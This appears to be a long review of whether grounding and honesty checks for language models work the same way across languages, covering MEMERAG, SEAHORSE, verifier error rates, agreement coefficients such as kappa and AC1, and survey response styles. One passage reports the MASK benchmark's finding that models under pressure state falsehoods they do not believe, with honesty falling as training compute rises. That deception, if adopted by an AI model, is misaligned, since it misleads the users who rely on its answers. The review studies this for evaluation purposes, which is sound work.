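# Do grounding and honesty checks work the same way across languages and annotation cultures?

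## What are grounding and honesty checks, and what would it mean for one to transfer?

A grounding check tests whether a given source text supports a statement. An honesty check tests whether a speaker, or an AI system, asserts what it has reason to believe and expresses the confidence it actually has. Researchers and developers run both on large language models, the systems behind chatbots and automatic summaries, because these models write just as fluently when they have no basis for what they write. Most of the checks were developed in English, with English guidelines and examples, and cut-off points chosen on English text. People now apply them to systems that answer in dozens of languages, and it is not obvious that a check measures the same thing or has the same error rate in each one.

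### Grounding, factuality and honesty

A BBC article reports that Zac Goldsmith has won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London, and a short answer based on it reads "Zac Goldsmith will contest the 2016 London mayoral election." The election did take place in 2016, so the answer is true, but the article never gives the year. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, used this article to separate grounding, which they and many others call faithfulness, from factuality. A statement is grounded if the source supports it, and factual if it is true, whatever the source contains. The year is therefore factual but not grounded. If the article contained a misprint, a summary that copied it would be grounded but false.

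For the summarization systems of 2020, checking a summary against its source and checking it against the facts usually gave the same verdict. Annotators for Maynez and colleagues found unsupported content in more than 70% of one-sentence summaries, and over 90% of the material added from outside the article was also false. But the models with the most prior training had the highest share of true additions, so the two checks will probably disagree more often as training gives models more knowledge.

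The literature uses terms such as "factuality" and "faithfulness" inconsistently. According to the *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022), some authors treat the source as the "fact", which makes factuality and faithfulness the same thing. *Trusted Source Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) notes that "factual consistency" is another common name for agreement with a source, even when the source is wrong. A reader comparing two published scores therefore has to look up what material the annotators saw.

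Checking honesty instead means comparing the statement with what the system itself takes to be true. *Representation Engineering* (2023) calls a model truthful if it avoids asserting falsehoods and honest if it asserts what it thinks is true. If the correct answer is 2016, a model that says so when asked neutrally but writes "2017" because a user wants that year is dishonest, while one that answers "2017" both times is honest but mistaken.

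*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a test. It puts a model under pressure to misstate a checkable fact, then asks about the same fact three times in neutral words. If the answer is yes or no, it also asks two indirect questions. A second language model extracts the value each response commits to, and a program compares the values. If the neutral answers are inconsistent, the benchmark treats the model as having no belief about the fact, and so as unable to lie about it. The automatic verdicts matched the researchers' hand labels on 86.4% of 150 examples. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with training compute (a rank correlation of 0.87) while honesty fell (−0.60), so a test of knowledge is a poor substitute for a test of honesty.

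"Belief" here means only a stable answer to neutral questions. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) warns that where researchers cannot tell what a model assesses to be true, honesty is "operationally undefined". *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a wider usage of "honesty", in which an honest model must know the limits of its knowledge and express its uncertainty accurately. A model that states a guess as a certainty fails this standard even if it never contradicts itself.

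### How people make a check

*MEMERAG* (Cruz Blandón, Talur and colleagues, 2025) documents every step of a grounding check for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system fetches documents and then answers from them. It covers English, German, Spanish, French and Hindi.

The chain starts with guidelines, which asked annotators to decide whether each sentence was grounded in the fetched passages, "regardless of your world knowledge". In the first pilot, three people labelled ten English answers using a list of error types, and they agreed poorly. A shorter list did not help much. The team then drew a flow chart that made everyone follow the same reasoning, added a label for sentences that were "challenging to determine", and replaced the names of the finer error types with numbers, because annotators could misread the names. With these new instructions for the same concept, agreement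 on an index called AC1, defined below, rose from 0.45 to 0.81.

Native speakers labelled 2,322 sentences. Three people independently labelled ten answers in each language, and a single person labelled the other 240, so most of the "ground truth" in this well-made data set is one annotator's reading.

Developers then build or choose a verifier, an automatic method that labels statements as supported or not supported, and tune it to match the human labels as closely as possible. One kind of verifier is an entailment model, which researchers train on natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one text (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. In a grounding check, the source is the premise and the answer is the hypothesis. Another kind is an AI judge, a general language model that receives the source, the answer and written instructions,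 and returns a label or a grade. A third kind, a detector of internal signals, looks for a pattern in the numerical activity inside a model that goes with unsupported output.

The families mix in practice. *GSAR* (2026) describes one tool that splits an answer into single claims and has an AI judge count the supported ones, and another that shows the judge a pool of human-labelled errors. In *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026), an AI judge supplied the main labels for training an internal detector, so the judge's mistakes can pass into the detector. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) cites the usual complaints about judges (cost, poor reproducibility, a preference for their own output) as reasons to return to entailment models.

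Most verifiers return a number, and someone has to choose the threshold that turns it into a verdict. *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (2022) picks a separate threshold for each data set, using labelled examples set aside for tuning. *MiniCheck* (2024) fixes it at the midpoint of the scale, usually 0.5, on the reasonable ground that a user with a new task has no labelled examples to tune on. For an AI judge, the threshold can be part of the prompt's wording. The prompt in *Averaging Bias* (2026) includes the instruction "when in doubt, label the sentence as not faithful", which leaves the model to judge how much doubt is enough.

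GPT-4o mini, one of the judges that Cruz Blandón and colleagues tested, averaged 59.7% across the five languages with a bare prompt and 71.7% with a prompt that included the annotation guidelines and asked it to reason first. Guessing would give 50%. The score depends on the model, the prompt, the threshold and the group of annotators, and any of these may behave differently in another language.

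### Three meanings of "transfer"

Whether a check transfers from English to, say, Hindi is really three questions, and the answers can differ.

One question is whether the concept of support is the same across languages. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) defines support through entailment and keeps world knowledge separate from the document, but counts knowledge of the language as part of every document. This includes pragmatics, the things speakers convey without spelling them out. So what a Hindi sentence conveys to a Hindi reader belongs to the source, and a check that works from a literal English rendering may be using a source that conveys less than the one the annotators read. The same definitions also show how much a two-way label leaves out. The year in the Goldsmith answer is neither supported nor "fabricated", because the article implies it only when combined with common knowledge.

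People may share the concept and still apply it more or less strictly. The Goldsmith article says that Boris Johnson, then the mayor, "will step down next year", so anyone who knows the article dates from 2015 can work out the year of the election. A lenient annotator passes the sentence and a strict one does not, though both understand the task. If annotators in one language tend to be lenient and those in another strict, their labels will differ even on texts that match sentence for sentence.

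Finally, the verifier may make errors at different rates across languages. Even when the concept and the line are both fixed, an entailment model trained mostly on English can miss more unsupported sentences in Hindi, or wrongly flag more supported ones.

These failures look alike because each lowers the score in the second language, but they need different remedies. If the concept itself shifts between languages, the check needs new guidelines, and retraining won't fix the problem. If annotators draw the line in different places, they may need to be calibrated together, or the difference may be legitimate and the check should allow for it. Only the last failure is in the verifier itself.

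Researchers have seldom studied any of this for AI judges. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings ...* (2026) searched the titles and abstracts in the main archive of computational linguistics papers as of November 2025. Of 650 papers that matched the terms for AI judges, 49 also contained a term such as "multilingual" or "low-resource", and 33 of those, about one in twenty of the 650, used a model to evaluate output. The search misses papers that tested other languages without mentioning them in the title or abstract, so the true share is somewhat higher.

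### Measuring a verifier's errors

Two rates describe what a verifier does at a given threshold. *Sensitivity* is the share of unsupported statements that it flags. *Specificity* is the share of supported statements that it lets pass. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the two:

balanced accuracy = (sensitivity + specificity) / 2

Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, misleads when one label dominates. If 90 of 100 sentences have support, a verifier that passes everything is 90% accurate and useless; its sensitivity is 0, its specificity is 1 and its balanced accuracy is 0.5. (Some authors, Cruz Blandón and colleagues among them, treat "supported" as the positive class, which swaps the names of the two rates and leaves their average unchanged.)

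Balanced accuracy averages two rates, so it can hide large differences in either one. On French answers, GPT-4o mini passed 87.2% of the supported sentences and caught 60.3% of the unsupported ones, for a balanced accuracy of 73.7%. Llama 3.2 90B passed 92.5% and caught 33.8%, for 63.2%. The ten-point gap in balanced accuracy understates the difference for anyone who relies on the check to stop errors, since Llama let two thirds of them through. The average could also hide a difference between languages for a single judge. If its sensitivity were 0.9 and its specificity 0.5 in one language, and the reverse in another, its balanced accuracy would be 0.7 in both.

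AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a detector scores a random bad item above a random good one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *TRUE* (2022), an influential comparison of grounding verifiers, recommended it for that reason. *Schroedinger's Threshold* (Opitz, 2024) showed that a verifier with a good AUROC can still be inaccurate once a threshold is set. Opitz took eleven verifiers and nine English data sets, tuned each verifier's threshold on eight of the sets and measured plain accuracy on the ninth. On one collection of summaries, a similarity-based verifier had a respectable AUROC of 0.77 but an accuracy of 21.3%. It ranked the sentences roughly correctly, but its threshold was wrong for that collection. Averaged over all nine sets, the verifier with the best AUROC was not the one with the best accuracy.

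None of those sets differed in language. Changing the language can also shift scores up or down together, so an AUROC that holds steady from English to Hindi is no evidence that the English threshold still works.

### Measuring agreement between people

The human labels need a measure too. Raw agreement is the share of items to which two people give the same label, and its weakness is that two careless people who nearly always answer "supported" will agree most of the time. Chance-corrected coefficients subtract a baseline:

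coefficient = (observed agreement − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

These agreement coefficients differ in their baseline, the agreement expected by chance. Cohen's kappa is for two raters, and its baseline is how often they would agree if each assigned labels at random in their own usual proportions. Fleiss' kappa handles any number of raters and pools their proportions. Gwet's AC1, for two labels, uses 2p(1 − p), where p is the pooled share of one label. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) points out that in all these cases "chance" agreement comes from a model of how people would label if they had nothing in common, not from observation.

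An example shows how much that choice matters. Two raters label 100 sentences. They agree that 90 are supported and 2 are unsupported. Only the first rater calls another 4 unsupported, and only the second calls the remaining 4 unsupported.

- Raw agreement is (90 + 2) / 100 = 0.92.
- Each rater used "supported" 94 times and "unsupported" 6 times, so the baseline for kappa is 0.94 × 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.887. Kappa is (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or about 0.29. Fleiss' kappa comes out the same, because the two raters' proportions are equal.
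- The baseline for AC1 is 2 × 0.94 × 0.06 = 0.113. AC1 is (0.92 − 0.113) / (1 − 0.113), or about 0.91.

On the usual verbal scales for kappa, 0.29 is poor or at best fair, while 0.91 looks excellent, yet both come from the same hundred sentences. If the labels had split evenly, with 46 sentences jointly labeled supported, 46 jointly labeled unsupported and the same eight disagreements, both coefficients would be 0.84.

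Statisticians call the low value the kappa paradox. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017) report an example in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*. Three evaluators classified 57 clinical trials, and one of them put every trial in the same class. Observed agreement was 0.842, kappa was 0.042 and AC1 was 0.881. They advise always using AC1, but that seems too quick because, as *Multi-Label Agreement* reports from the statistical literature, replacing kappa with AC1 changes what is being estimated. In the worked example, at least one rater objected to each of ten sentences, but both objected to only two of them. Anyone using the labels to catch unsupported sentences has good reason to worry about that disagreement, which AC1 does not show.

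For comparing languages the trouble is that the label mix alone moves both coefficients. Gwet (2002), in *Inter-Rater Reliability*, worked out what happens when two raters are equally good throughout, each with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9, and only the share of positive items changes. With "unsupported" as the positive label, the figures are these:

| Share of sentences that are unsupported | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
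|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.82 | 0.07 | 0.78 |
| 5% | 0.82 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 10% | 0.82 | 0.39 | 0.74 |
| 30% | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 50% | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Imagine that a system leaves 5% of its sentences unsupported in one language and 30% in another, and that the annotators in both languages are equally good. Kappa would make the annotators in the second language look far more reliable (0.60 against 0.25), while AC1 would make those in the first look somewhat better (0.76 against 0.67). Comparing agreement across languages therefore requires both the coefficient and the count of each label, preferably with the full table of which annotator gave which label. The same holds for agreement between an AI judge and people.

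In the grounding labels of Cruz Blandón and colleagues, the ranking of languages by annotator agreement depends on the coefficient. By AC1, English ranks first of the five languages at 0.93 and German last at 0.84. By Fleiss' kappa, German ranks second at 0.81 and English third at 0.77. The samples are also small, ranging from 13 sentences (English) to 31 (German), which is why James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to these measures, calls for confidence intervals alongside every coefficient. With three annotators and 13 sentences, a single dissenting label on a sentence lowers raw agreement by five points, which is more than the AC1 gap between English (0.93) and Spanish (0.91).

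## Do annotators in different languages agree on what a source supports?

The agreement figures quoted so far from Cruz Blandón and colleagues cover only the verdict, supported or not supported. Their annotators also had to give a reason for each verdict, and they agreed far less on the reasons.

### Verdicts and reasons in five languages

The questions come from MIRACL, a collection of questions that people wrote in their own languages, with passages retrieved automatically from Wikipedia. Hindi annotators therefore judged answers to questions that Hindi speakers had asked, and each language had a different set of questions. Five language models wrote the answers from five passages each, so an annotator had about 450 to 610 words of source to check. To make this easier, another model, Llama 3 70B, highlighted the source sentences that might support the answer. The highlighting probably raised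 agreement, because everyone looked in the same place first. If Llama finds evidence better in English than in Hindi, the highlighting also helped English annotators more than Hindi annotators.

After giving a verdict, annotators followed a flow chart to one of ten reasons, such as "direct paraphrase" for a supported sentence or "nuance shift" for an unsupported one. In the small triple-labelled sample, AC1 for the reason ranged from 0.63 in English to 0.18 in Hindi. The Hindi figure rests on only 17 sentences, so it is weak evidence that Hindi speakers agree on verdicts but not on the reasons for them. Cruz Blandón and colleagues also built a much larger set, with 150 questions per language and five annotators for every sentence. It has 208 sentences in Hindi, 226 in English and up to 370 in French.

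| Language | Verdict, small sample (AC1) | Reason, small sample | Verdict, large sample | Reason, large sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| German | 0.84 | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| Spanish | 0.91 | 0.30 | 0.91 | 0.39 |
| French | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| Hindi | 0.89 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 0.33 |

In the larger set, the gap between English and Hindi in agreement on reasons shrinks from 0.45 to 0.08, and French and German annotators agree on reasons more than English ones do. For agreement on verdicts, English drops from first place to third, Hindi and Spanish tie for first, and French comes last. Annotators of the larger set could not choose "challenging to determine", so they had to give a definite verdict on doubtful sentences, which may have lowered agreement in some languages more than in others.

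Part of the French-Hindi gap could come from the mix of labels, since AC1 rises when one label dominates. In the main data set, annotators called 74% of Hindi sentences supported and 62% of French ones. In Gwet's calculation, which assumes equally good annotators, that difference would move AC1 by about 0.03. The observed gap is 0.19, so most of it has some other cause.

In all five languages, annotators agree much more on the verdict than on the reason for it, so the verdict is the safer basis for a check. A verifier that also names the type of error is hard to grade against these data, because in most cases the "correct" type is one annotator's choice, and a second annotator might well have chosen another.

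### Different texts or different habits?

The reasons differ a lot between languages. The table shows the main ones as percentages of all sentences in each language.

| Verdict and reason | English | German | Spanish | French | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported: direct paraphrase | 8.5 | 41.7 | 25.0 | 33.7 | 40.7 |
| Supported: logical conclusion | 41.2 | 28.2 | 30.4 | 28.0 | 5.7 |
| Supported: other | 15.5 | 1.3 | 10.3 | 0.4 | 27.4 |
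| Not supported: adds new information | 7.0 | 9.6 | 16.0 | 15.0 | 14.8 |
| Not supported: wrong reasoning | 10.0 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 0.3 |
| Not supported: nuance shift | 6.8 | 0.6 | 4.3 | 5.6 | 1.7 |

Cruz Blandón and colleagues attribute the differences to the questions, which differ in every language, and to the accuracy of the models that answered them. This explanation has some merit. Spanish answers averaged 52 words and Hindi answers 24, and a longer answer has more room for added information. The models' performance also varied by language, with no consistent pattern. One model had support for 53% of its English sentences and 74% of its German ones, while another had support for 61% in English and 80% in French.

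Still, some of the differences look more like labelling habits. "Other" is for supported sentences that fit neither of the two named reasons, and it is hard to think of a kind of question that would put 27% of Hindi sentences there but only 0.4% of French ones. English annotators chose "logical conclusion" more often than any other group did, and "wrong reasoning" at least five times as often. These two labels, which both treat the step from source to answer as an inference, cover 51% of English sentences and 6% of Hindi ones. The English questions may have needed more inference, or English annotators may have chosen "logical conclusion" where Hindi annotators chose "paraphrase" or "other".

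One published example shows how much the categories leave to the annotator's judgment. Asked for a well-known university in Pennsylvania, a model began its German answer with "Hier sind einige Beispiele:" ("Here are some examples:"). The annotator marked this sentence as unsupported and gave "contradiction" as the reason. The sentence hardly makes a claim that a source could contradict, and another annotator could just as reasonably have accepted it.

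When five people label the same sentence in the larger set, they see the same question, source and answer, but AC1 for the reason is still only 0.33 to 0.53. This is some evidence that personal habits account for part of the variation. The data cannot show whether Hindi annotators as a group have different habits from English annotators, because no sentence exists in both languages and any difference between the groups could come from the texts they labeled.

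### AI judges graded against these labels

The same uncertainty affects the AI judges that Cruz Blandón and colleagues tested. They gave four models the source and the answer and scored the verdicts by balanced accuracy, excluding sentences that annotators had found hard to judge. GPT-4o mini's improvement over the bare prompt came almost entirely from the annotators' guidelines. Asking it to reason first raised its average score only from 59.7% to 61.4%, while adding the guidelines without asking for reasoning raised it to 71.6%. The model evidently could do the task but lacked the annotators' definition of it.

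That gain was 10 points in English, 11 in German, 15 in French and 16 in Spanish, but only 1.6 in Hindi, where the score rose from 72.2% to 73.8%. Without guidelines, the judge matched the Hindi annotators about as closely as it matched the others with guidelines.

Averaged over the four judges, with guidelines and reasoning, the scores were 63.4% in English, 65.8% in Spanish, 68.4% in German, 69.1% in French and 72.4% in Hindi. The low English score is surprising for models trained mostly on English. It is more likely that the Hindi items were easier than that the judges were better at Hindi. Some types of item are harder than others. In French, GPT-4o mini passed 93% of the direct paraphrases but 80% of the logical conclusions, and it caught only 8 of 30 nuance shifts. The English set is harder because it has many conclusions and few paraphrases.

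A rough calculation suggests that the mix of reasons could explain GPT-4o mini's higher balanced accuracy in Hindi than in English. The calculation leaves out supported sentences labelled "other" and assumes that the model had the same success rate for each reason in every language as it had in French. On this basis, the mix alone would put Hindi about 6 points above English, and the actual difference was 5.8 points. The match supports the view that the reasons reflect real differences between the texts, but only weakly, because the standard errors are close to 3 points in each language and some of the French rates rest on ten or twenty sentences.

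The guidelines in the prompt also cover more than grounding. One of the eight reasons for marking an answer "not supported" is that it fails to address the question. That is a matter of relevance, which the annotators labelled separately. The published prompt contains the passages and the answer but not the question, so a judge that follows this instruction has to guess what was asked.

### Is English the most consistent language?

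*SEAHORSE* (2023), an older and much larger set of ratings from Google, gives little reason to think so. It contains 96,645 summaries in German, English, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese, which people rated by answering yes, no or unsure to six questions. The fourth question, a grounding check, is whether all the information in the summary is attributable to the article. Raters applied it strictly. Human-written reference summaries passed only 54% of the time, while summaries from a model that tended to copy whole sentences from the article passed 71%.

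Most summaries in *SEAHORSE* had one rater, but some had more, so their ratings can be compared. Pairs of raters gave the same answer on attribution 81% of the time in German, 74% in Spanish and Turkish, 71% in Russian, 69% in English and 68% in Vietnamese. These percentages are not corrected for chance agreement, and their order may depend heavily on the share of summaries that passed in each language. Suppose raters in two languages are equally consistent, with a kappa of 0.40. If 80% of summaries pass in one language and 50% in the other, raw agreement is 81% in the first and 70% in the second. That 11-point gap is nearly as large as the 12-point gap between German and English. *SEAHORSE* reports only one chance-corrected figure for attribution, a Krippendorff's alpha (a coefficient similar to kappa) of 0.47 for all six languages combined.

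The raters for languages other than English also all spoke English, and they worked from English instructions with examples in the language they were rating. Every rater trained on summaries with agreed ratings and had to do well on them before starting. The training probably made ratings more similar across languages than ordinary readers' ratings would be, so the figures are weak evidence of how a Vietnamese reader with no English would judge a Vietnamese summary.

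Agreement does come out highest for English in a newer data set, *Halluverse-M3* (Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), with a kappa of 0.83, compared with 0.79 for Arabic, 0.76 for Turkish and 0.74 for Hindi. Its annotators had a different task. The team machine-translated English reference answers and dialogue summaries, had native speakers check the translations, and then had a language model insert one false element into each text. Two native speakers per language compared the original with the edited version and labelled the change as a wrong entity, a wrong relation or an invented statement. They gave a null label if the edit was ungrammatical or introduced nothing false.

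Finding the one change between two short texts is easier than searching 500 words of source for support, which helps explain the high agreement figures. The null label makes the languages harder to compare because it covers two unrelated faults, and annotators used it more in Turkish and Hindi, where the editing model often broke the grammar when it changed a relation. Some of the extra disagreement in those languages may therefore be about whether a clumsy sentence counts as ungrammatical. Abdaljalil and colleagues mention "linguistic complexity" as a cause, but the model's weaker Turkish and Hindi would lower agreement in much the same way.

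The ranking is not stable either. *HalluVerse25* (2025), an earlier data set made in a very similar way, has a kappa of 0.81 for Turkish, 0.75 for English and 0.72 for Arabic. Each language had two annotators, so replacing one person could change the order. Agreement also varies more across three English question sets in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) than across the four languages of *Halluverse-M3*. Kappa on those sets, which had about a hundred answers each, was 0.69, 0.80 and 0.83, and the confidence interval for the lowest figure runs from 0.54 to 0.82.

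### How the procedure changes agreement

Annotators for Mu-SHROOM, a 2025 data set in 14 languages, have a more demanding task, because they mark the exact stretches of an answer that are wrong. They check against Wikipedia in general, so the data set tests factuality more than grounding, but the difficulties of marking are similar. *Annotating Hallucinations in Question-Answering using Rewriting* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines the Chinese part, where up to six people marked each answer. On average, 195 tokens (the small units into which software divides text) per answer were marked by at least half of the annotators, but only 30 were marked by all of them. Some disagreements were trivial, such as whether a stray percent sign belongs to the error. In one answer, the final label covers only two of the three characters of the word for "producer". Chinese has no spaces between words,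 so annotators get less help in deciding where an error begins and ends than they would in English or Spanish. Agreement on marked spans could differ between languages for that reason alone.

Liu and colleagues then gave the same 150 Chinese answers to 40 new participants and asked them to correct the text, using Google or GPT-4o to check facts. They counted any text the participants deleted as marked. Raw agreement per token rose from 0.46 to 0.76. That rise is larger than the 0.13 gap in raw agreement on attribution between the most and least consistent languages in *SEAHORSE*.

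The people, the tools and the number of annotators per answer changed along with the instructions, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the instructions. The figure of 0.46 is also suspiciously low. With five or six annotators, the formula cannot give less than 0.40 for any token, and it gives 1 for every token that nobody marked. An average of 0.46 would mean that annotators split almost evenly over nearly every token, unless the calculation left out the unmarked ones. The true improvement may therefore be smaller. But the number of tokens that all annotators marked rose from 30 to 157, so the new procedure very probably helped.

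Background knowledge mattered as well. Participants from outside computer science, most of them from the humanities, deleted about a quarter more tokens than the computer scientists. Liu and colleagues suggest that they knew more about the history and art that many of the questions concern. Background knowledge can matter even when annotators have the source in front of them. *FaithBench* (2024), which uses English news summaries, reports that its eleven annotators, most of them specialists in this kind of error and three of them native speakers of English, had trouble in a pilot with passages full of European sports terms. A reader who doesn't know how a cup tie works cannot tell whether "went through on away goals" supports "were knocked out". Annotators in different countries know different things, so a single English test set may be easy for one national group and hard for another, whatever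 standards of support they apply.

### Disagreement that instructions do not remove

Cruz Blandón and colleagues took the remaining disagreement over reasons as a hint that the task has an "irreducible subjectivity". Researchers studying natural language inference, from which many grounding checks derive, had reached a similar view years earlier. In 2019, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski asked people to rate premise-hypothesis pairs from five popular data sets on a scale of entailment instead of choosing a label. According to *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020), people disagreed on particular pairs because they interpreted the situation differently, even though the data sets had reported high agreement.

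The same paper also describes disagreements that arose because its own crowdworkers found it hard to imagine a scenario other than the obvious one. In those cases, usually only one label was right. A researcher who sees only the labels cannot easily tell these disagreements from those between legitimate readings. The difference matters when annotators in different languages disagree, because more training can help people consider scenarios they overlooked, but training them out of a legitimate reading just replaces their judgement with the trainer's.

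Annotators seem to disagree on many grounding labels. *SemEval-2024 Shared Task 6* (2024), the predecessor of Mu-SHROOM, collected yes-or-no labels from several people per output. If the intuition were clear, annotators would have been almost unanimous on nearly all outputs, but they were not. The organizers add that they had few annotators per item, so some of the spread could be sampling noise. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) argues for detecting ambiguous NLI items instead of forcing one label on them.

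The usual majority vote can exaggerate differences between languages on such items. Suppose 60% of annotators in one language would pass the sentence about Zac Goldsmith and the 2016 election, and 40% in another. With three annotators drawn at random, the majority says "supported" 65% of the time in the first language and 35% of the time in the second. Voting turns a 20-point difference in opinion into a 30-point difference in labels, and the gap widens with more voters. Publishing how many annotators chose each label avoids this. It would also let researchers make the comparison that Cruz Blandón and colleagues propose, between the spread of a judge's answers when it labels the same item several times and the spread among people.

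### Why agreement within a language does not show a shared threshold

The coefficients above show that Hindi annotators agree with each other, as do English annotators. None of them compares annotators across languages, so the two groups could still have different standards for when a source supports a claim.

Imagine 100 answers with equivalent English and Hindi versions. The source plainly supports 60 of them and plainly does not support 20. The other 20 need a small step beyond the text, such as inferring the year of the election. All the English annotators pass those 20, and all the Hindi annotators reject them. Within each language, annotators agree perfectly, so kappa and AC1 are both 1. Between the languages, they agree on 80 answers. The agreement expected by chance is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.56) / 0.44, or about 0.55.

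Suppose a verifier that reproduces the English labels perfectly is used on the Hindi versions. Hindi annotators consider 40 answers unsupported, and the verifier flags 20 of them, so its sensitivity drops from 1 to 0.5. This happens even though the verifier processes Hindi without error and both groups of annotators were completely consistent. Conversely, a verifier tuned on the Hindi labels would flag 20 of the 80 answers that English annotators accept, for a specificity of 0.75.

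The share of sentences marked as supported doesn't show how strict the annotators were either. When annotators pass more sentences in Hindi than in French, the models may have stayed closer to their sources in Hindi, or the Hindi annotators may have been more lenient, perhaps from a general readiness to agree.

To separate them, researchers need people to judge the same items in both languages. One way is to have bilingual raters label each item in one language and then, once they have had time to forget it, in the other. Half the raters start in each language. Because the same person gives both labels, a consistent difference must come from the language of the text or from the translation. But bilinguals may apply the standards of one language to the other, and their results might not hold for people who speak only one.

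The other way is to have several national groups rate the same items. If all of them read the English version, the text is constant, but some groups are reading a foreign language. Translations let each group read its own language, but any mistranslation then looks like a difference in standards. Doing both, and including some items first written in the other languages, would show how large these effects are. The main comparison is between how often raters agree within a group and how often they agree across groups. If the rates are the same, the groups are interchangeable. If raters agree less across groups, and one group is nearly always stricter, the groups have different thresholds for what counts as support.

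Some existing data sets come close to testing this. *SEAHORSE* had bilingual raters, but each group's ratings cover a separate set of articles. *Halluverse-M3* has parallel originals, but grammatical errors peculiar to Turkish and Hindi suggest that the model edited each language separately, so annotators may not have seen equivalent pairs. In *CrossHallu* (2026), an annotator fluent in Arabic and English labelled 180 question-answer pairs and agreed with GPT-4o's labels on 91% of them, with kappa and AC1 both at 0.82. Because only one person checked the AI labels, the result doesn't show whether other Arabic and English speakers would label the pairs the same way.

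A direct test could be small. If two groups judged the same 200 items and disagreed on 20, with one group stricter on 15 of those, a split at least that uneven would arise by chance only about 4% of the time.

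## Do rating habits and cultural norms change the labels people give?

People in different countries can hold the same opinion and still give different ratings. Survey researchers have studied this problem for decades, and they use the term *response style* for a person's habit of using a rating scale in a certain way, whatever the question. Acquiescent respondents tend to agree, extreme respondents favour the ends of the scale, and midpoint respondents favour the middle. If these habits differ between countries, they could change grounding labels even when annotators interpret the source the same way.

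### Response styles in surveys

People in different countries often use the same response options differently. Ulitzsch, Henninger and Meiser (2024), in *Differences in response-scale usage are ubiquitous in cross-country comparisons*, point out that comparisons between countries usually assume they use them in the same way. According to *Clusters of cultures*, a study of family values across Europe, earlier surveys found more acquiescence in Spain, Italy and Greece than in Germany, France and England. Older and less educated people also agree more often, so a difference in who signs up as a rater can be mistaken for a national trait.

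A scale has *measurement invariance* if it measures the same thing in the same way in every group. In the usual model, a person's rating is

rating = intercept + loading × perceived support + error

The loading is the number of scale points the rating rises for each unit of perceived support, and the intercept is the rating when perceived support is zero. If two groups have the same loading, researchers can compare how their ratings correlate with other measures. To compare averages, they also need equal intercepts, and acquiescence, the tendency to agree regardless of content, raises the intercept. If the second group acquiesces more, two groups that perceive equal support might average 3.0 and 3.4 on a five-point scale, and an observer would wrongly conclude that the second group had read better-grounded texts. Extreme responding instead inflates the spread of ratings and weakens correlations,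 according to *Advancing Research on Racial–Ethnic Health Disparities*.

The language of a questionnaire can itself change people's answers. Harzing (2004), in *Does Language Influence Response Styles?*, tested this with business students in 14 countries. Collaborators assigned students an English questionnaire or a translation, as randomly as they could, so that students in the same country answered in different languages. Harzing standardised each student's answers to remove differences in scale use, and kept only the comparisons in which native-language answers differed from British ones. Language then changed the average answer in 25 of 51 comparisons on cultural values and 16 of 34 on the ideal job, but in only 5 of 21 on the more neutral topic of reasons for choosing a course. Grounding questions look more like the neutral ones, but even those show some effect, since chance would produce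 only about one difference in 21.

Standardising may also remove too much, because extreme answers are sometimes well informed. In *What if fully agree doesn't mean the same thing across cultures?* (2017), Harzing reports that respondents who knew more about differences between countries gave more extreme answers to questions about behaviour, probably because they were more confident.

These national differences may not carry straight over to annotation. Reynolds, Diamantopoulos and Simintiras (2006), in *The impact of response styles on the stability of cross-national comparisons*, found that they change with the format of the question. A yes-or-no label has no extreme or middle options, so the response style that remains is mostly acquiescence, the tendency to agree. It could affect the attribution question in *SEAHORSE*, since a rater inclined to say yes will pass more summaries. Asking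 half the raters whether the summary contains anything the article does not support would reverse the effect, because a yes would then count against the summary. A group that said yes unusually often to both questions would be showing a habit of agreeing, and its raters might be no more lenient about evidence than anyone else.

### Strict raters and raters who see less support

In a simple model of strictness, each rater forms an impression of how well the source supports a sentence, and says "supported" if that impression exceeds a cut-off. Suppose two groups of raters form the same impressions, which follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1. Raters with a cut-off of 0 will call 69% of the sentences supported, while stricter raters with a cut-off of 0.5 will call 50% supported.

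Unfortunately, a group with a cut-off of 0 whose impressions average 0 would also arrive at 50%.

Strict raters are easier to tell from raters who see less support when it is known which sentences really lack it, for instance because researchers inserted the errors themselves. Signal detection theory then separates raters' ability to discriminate from their tendency to give one answer. Suppose impressions average 1 for supported sentences and −1 for unsupported ones. With a cut-off of 0, raters pass 84% of the supported sentences and flag 84% of the unsupported ones. Raising the cut-off to 0.5 changes these figures to 69% and 93%, while the AUROC stays at 0.92. If the raters instead found the two kinds harder to tell apart, with averages of 0.5 and −0.5, both rates would be 69% at a cut-off of 0 and the AUROC would drop to 0.76. This method cannot distinguish a stricter cut-off from impressions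 that are lower by the same amount for every sentence.

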